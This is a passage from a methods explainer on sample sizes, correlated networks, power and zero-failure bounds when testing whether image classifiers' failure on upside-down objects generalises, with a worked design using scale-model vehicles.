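| On other networks, for other objects | 10.5 |

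Treating all 30,000 comparisons as independent gives a standard error of about 0.25 points. That is roughly right for the first claim, but about 40 times too small for the last. The researcher could not detect this underestimate from the data, because estimating how much networks differ requires more than one network. They would have to take that estimate from other studies or test more networks.

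A small sample of objects also limits a study's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. Judd and colleagues plot power for experiments with 8 or 32 items as the number of participants rises from 4 to 4,096. Power levels off at a maximum that depends on the size of the effect, the number of items and how much the items vary. By the same reasoning, adding networks or renders to a study of 17 objects can raise its power only up to a fixed maximum.

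Researchers can reduce the variation between objects by choosing similar ones, but the result then applies to a narrower range of objects. For example, only 17 of about thirty 3D models passed Abbas and Deny's check on upright objects. This selection makes the effect of pose easier to see, but it limits the result to objects that are easy to recognise in their usual position.

The formula assumes that the objects are a random sample of those the claim covers. Few studies meet this condition, because researchers use the 3D models they can find, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the calculated one. The views are not independent either. Abbas and Deny turned each object in steps of 2 degrees, so neighbouring renders look almost the same, and 180 of them provide less information than 180 unrelated views. This similarity matters much more for a claim about one object than for a general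 claim, because the views add hardly any uncertainty to the general claim.

### Why related networks count for less

The formula also assumes that the networks are unrelated. If they learnt from the same photographs, their paired effects may all be too high or too low for the same reason, and averaging will not remove the shared error. When every pair of networks has the same correlation *r*, the effective number of networks is

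*effective number = I / (1 + (I − 1)r)*

Here *r* is 0 if the networks tested are no more alike than any two networks the claim covers, and 1 if they are interchangeable. At *r* = 0.5, the effective number of networks in a sample of 38 is 38/19.5, or about two. It would also be about two for a thousand networks, because it cannot exceed 1/*r*. In the example with 17 objects, the standard error would rise from 4.0 to about 8 points.

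The value of *r* for Abbas and Deny's collection is unknown, but many of its networks are closely related. Twenty-eight of the 38 were trained on ImageNet or the larger dataset that contains it, and most of the other ten were trained further on ImageNet. Some differ mainly in input image size, such as two versions of the transformer Swin-L.

Researchers cannot estimate *r* from a group of networks that share one training set. If training on ImageNet made every network's paired effect 7 points too large, the results would agree, and the estimate would look precise despite the error. Researchers could detect the error only by testing networks trained on other images.

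#### Choosing the networks

Suppose that half of the variance between networks comes from their training sets and half from everything else. With the earlier standard deviation of 10 points, each half is 50. If the networks are spread evenly over *F* unrelated training sets, they contribute 50/*F* + 50/*I* to the variance of the mean:

| Networks tested | Training sets | Contribution to the variance |
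|---|---|---|
| 38 | 1 | 51.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 55.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 10 | 7.5 |

The first row repeats the *r* = 0.5 case. Ten networks from ten training sets provide far more evidence than 38 from one, so it makes sense to list the available training sets first and then pick networks from each.

Networks that share a training set should differ in architecture. The full collection should also include several training methods, such as learning from labels, captions and unlabelled pictures. These features need to vary separately where possible.

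Some networks are related in less obvious ways. LLaVA shares an image encoder with CLIP, and some other networks were trained on pictures that CLIP selected. Several training sets come from the same parts of the web and may share pictures. Further training on ImageNet makes otherwise different networks more alike, so versions without this training are preferable if they can name the objects.

Researchers should leave the source network out of the average, because they already know that it fails. They should choose the other networks by a rule that ignores scores on overturned objects, such as taking the most widely used network of each type.

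### How many pairs of photographs?

For a single network, the number of photographs needed depends on how small a drop in accuracy the researchers want to detect. It also depends on how many pairs have one image the network gets right and one it gets wrong, because only those pairs affect the measured drop.

Let *c* be the share of pairs that change in either direction and *d* the drop in accuracy. The number of pairs needed is approximately

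*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (c − d²) / d²*

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a drop of size *d* if it exists.

Suppose that 20% of pairs change, with 12.5% going from right to wrong and 7.5% from wrong to right. The drop is then 5 points, and the researchers need 7.84 × (0.20 − 0.0025) / 0.0025, or about 620 pairs. Larger drops need far fewer:

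| Drop to detect (points) | Pairs that change | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | about 3,900 |
| 5 | 20% | about 620 |
| 5 | 10% | about 310 |
| 10 | 20% | about 150 |
| 30 | 36% | about 25 |

The last row matches the earlier example, in which turning over 100 objects made a classifier fail on 33 it had recognized and recognize 3 it had missed. A small studio test can detect an effect that large, although the formula is only a rough guide for so few pairs.

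The two rows for a 5-point drop show that a fixed camera and steady light could halve the number of photographs needed. Without them, some pairs change because the camera moved or the sun went behind a cloud, and these changes hide the effect of the perturbation.

The formula assumes that every pair shows a different object. If researchers take ten pairs of each of 62 toy buses, and results for the same bus have a correlation of 0.2, the 620 pairs count as only 620 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 220, independent pairs. This is the same calculation as for related networks. It also applies to the 10,000 frames that Abbas and Deny took from videos of objects, because they usually took many frames of the same object, such as a bench or toaster, from one video.

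### What does it mean to find no failures?

If a network's true failure rate on a type of photograph is *p*, the chance that it names the object correctly in all *n* photographs tested is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. For more than about 30 photographs, this rate is close to 3/*n*.

| Photographs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
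|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A network could therefore name five photographs of overturned buses correctly and still fail on almost half of all such photographs. Even if it named 300 correctly, it could still fail on one in a hundred, which might be too many for a self-driving car.

These limits hold only for photographs like those in the sample. Three hundred frames of one overturned bus could support a limit of 1% for that bus in that place, if the frames were different enough to count as independent, but they would provide little evidence about other buses.

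The same calculation applies to networks. If ten unrelated networks all do worse on overturned objects, up to 26% of comparable networks might still not have this problem.

### A complete check of overturned vehicles

Suppose one classifier has failed on renders of upside-down vehicles, and researchers want to know whether the failure is general. They first write down the claim: "Turning a road vehicle onto its roof lowers the accuracy of image-recognition networks on photographs by at least 10 points on average." The 10 points reflect a judgement about how large a drop would matter. They also record the networks, the vehicles, the scoring method and the analysis before they test any network on overturned vehicles from the new set. Otherwise they could keep adjusting the claim until it fits the results.

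Real buses are hard to turn over, so the main test uses detailed scale models, and its result applies most directly to scale models. The researchers buy 60, three from each of 20 ImageNet categories such as fire engine, tractor and school bus. None should be a vehicle from the original test. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* similarly argues that a replication in psychology needs new items as well as new participants, and often more items than the original had.

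The researchers choose 20 networks from ten training sets, with two architectures from each set where possible. Every network classifies images using the same 20 vehicle labels. The researchers also run the test on the source network, but report its results separately.

#### Photographs and renders

The researchers photograph each model vehicle in five places, first on its wheels and then on its roof, without moving the camera or the lights between the two shots. This produces 300 pairs. They draw the five places for each vehicle from a list of 50, because using the same five for every vehicle would sample very few backgrounds.

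They take a third photograph in each place after picking the vehicle up and putting it back on its wheels. Comparing the answers for the two upright photographs shows how often answers change when nothing relevant has changed.

They also scan the vehicles and render the same 300 pairs, using photographs of the empty places as backgrounds. This takes only 600 renders, far fewer than most studies of pose use, because more views would add little. The matching images let them calculate whether turning the vehicle over does more harm in renders than in photographs.

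People then name the vehicles in the photographs, choosing from the same 20 labels. Nobody sees the same vehicle both upright and overturned, since the first picture would reveal the answer to the second. The researchers drop a pair if most people cannot name the overturned vehicle, regardless of how the networks classified it.

Some model vehicles may look so unlike real ones that networks cannot name them even upright. To find these, the researchers show extra photographs, not used in the main test, to a network that is not among the 20. Screening on the main photographs would favour vehicles whose upright pictures happened to be easy for the network, and part of the later drop in accuracy would come from that selection rather than from the change in pose.

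#### Is the sample large enough?

With the invented standard deviations, the variance of the average paired effect in photographs has four parts. The networks contribute 7.5, as in the table of training sets. The vehicles contribute 225/60, or 3.75, if all 60 are unrelated. If half of the variance between vehicles comes from differences between their categories, they contribute 112.5/20 + 112.5/60, or 7.5. The interaction and the remaining variation together add only about 0.35. The standard error is therefore between 3.4 and 3.9 points, and the 95% interval extends roughly 8 points either way.

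The 300 pairs are also about enough to detect a 10-point drop in a single network. The table gives 150 for unrelated pairs, but with five pairs per vehicle and a correlation of 0.2, the number needed rises to 150 × (1 + 4 × 0.2), or 270.

All these figures depend on invented standard deviations. A small pilot with other vehicles would give better estimates of them, and the researchers could then adjust the numbers of networks and vehicles before the main test.

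#### The analysis and the result that would count against the claim

The main analysis averages the paired effect over the 20 networks and calculates its interval with a model that treats training sets, networks, vehicles and places as samples. The researchers check the renders first. If the new vehicles show no drop in the renders either, the failure was probably specific to the original 3D models, and the photographs cannot test whether it carries over from artificial images.

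If the renders do show the drop, the results for photographs could come out in several ways:

| Average drop in photographs (points) | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 17 to 33 | The failure is general among networks and vehicles of these kinds |
| 12 | 4 to 20 | The drop is real, but it may be smaller than 10 points |
| 6 | −2 to 14 | Undecided |
| 1 | −7 to 9 | The claim is wrong, because even the top of the interval is below 10 points |

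Only the last row is evidence against generality. The drop in the third row is not statistically significant, but that doesn't count against generality, because the interval still includes drops of more than 10 points. The researchers would need more training sets and vehicles to determine whether that failure generalizes.

An average can hide differences between groups of networks. If networks trained on ImageNet lost 40 points and those trained on captions lost none, the failure would be specific to a training set or method, even though the average loss was high. The researchers therefore decide in advance which groups to compare, because each extra comparison adds a chance of a false finding. With 20 comparisons at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false finding would be 64% if the comparisons were independent and no real differences existed.

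Sarkar uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction for this problem when he tests several factors at once. It sorts the results from smallest to largest *p*-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect. With three comparisons, the smallest *p*-value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05. Testing stops at the first *p*-value that is not below its limit.

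Tests on scale models don't show whether full-sized vehicles cause the same errors. To test this, the researchers could also collect 100 photographs of real overturned vehicles from news archives, each from a different accident, choosing them by caption without looking at any network's output. If a network that failed on the models classified all 100 correctly, its failure rate on such photographs would probably be below 3%. That would be strong evidence against extending the claim to real accidents for that network, even if the test with models had supported it.
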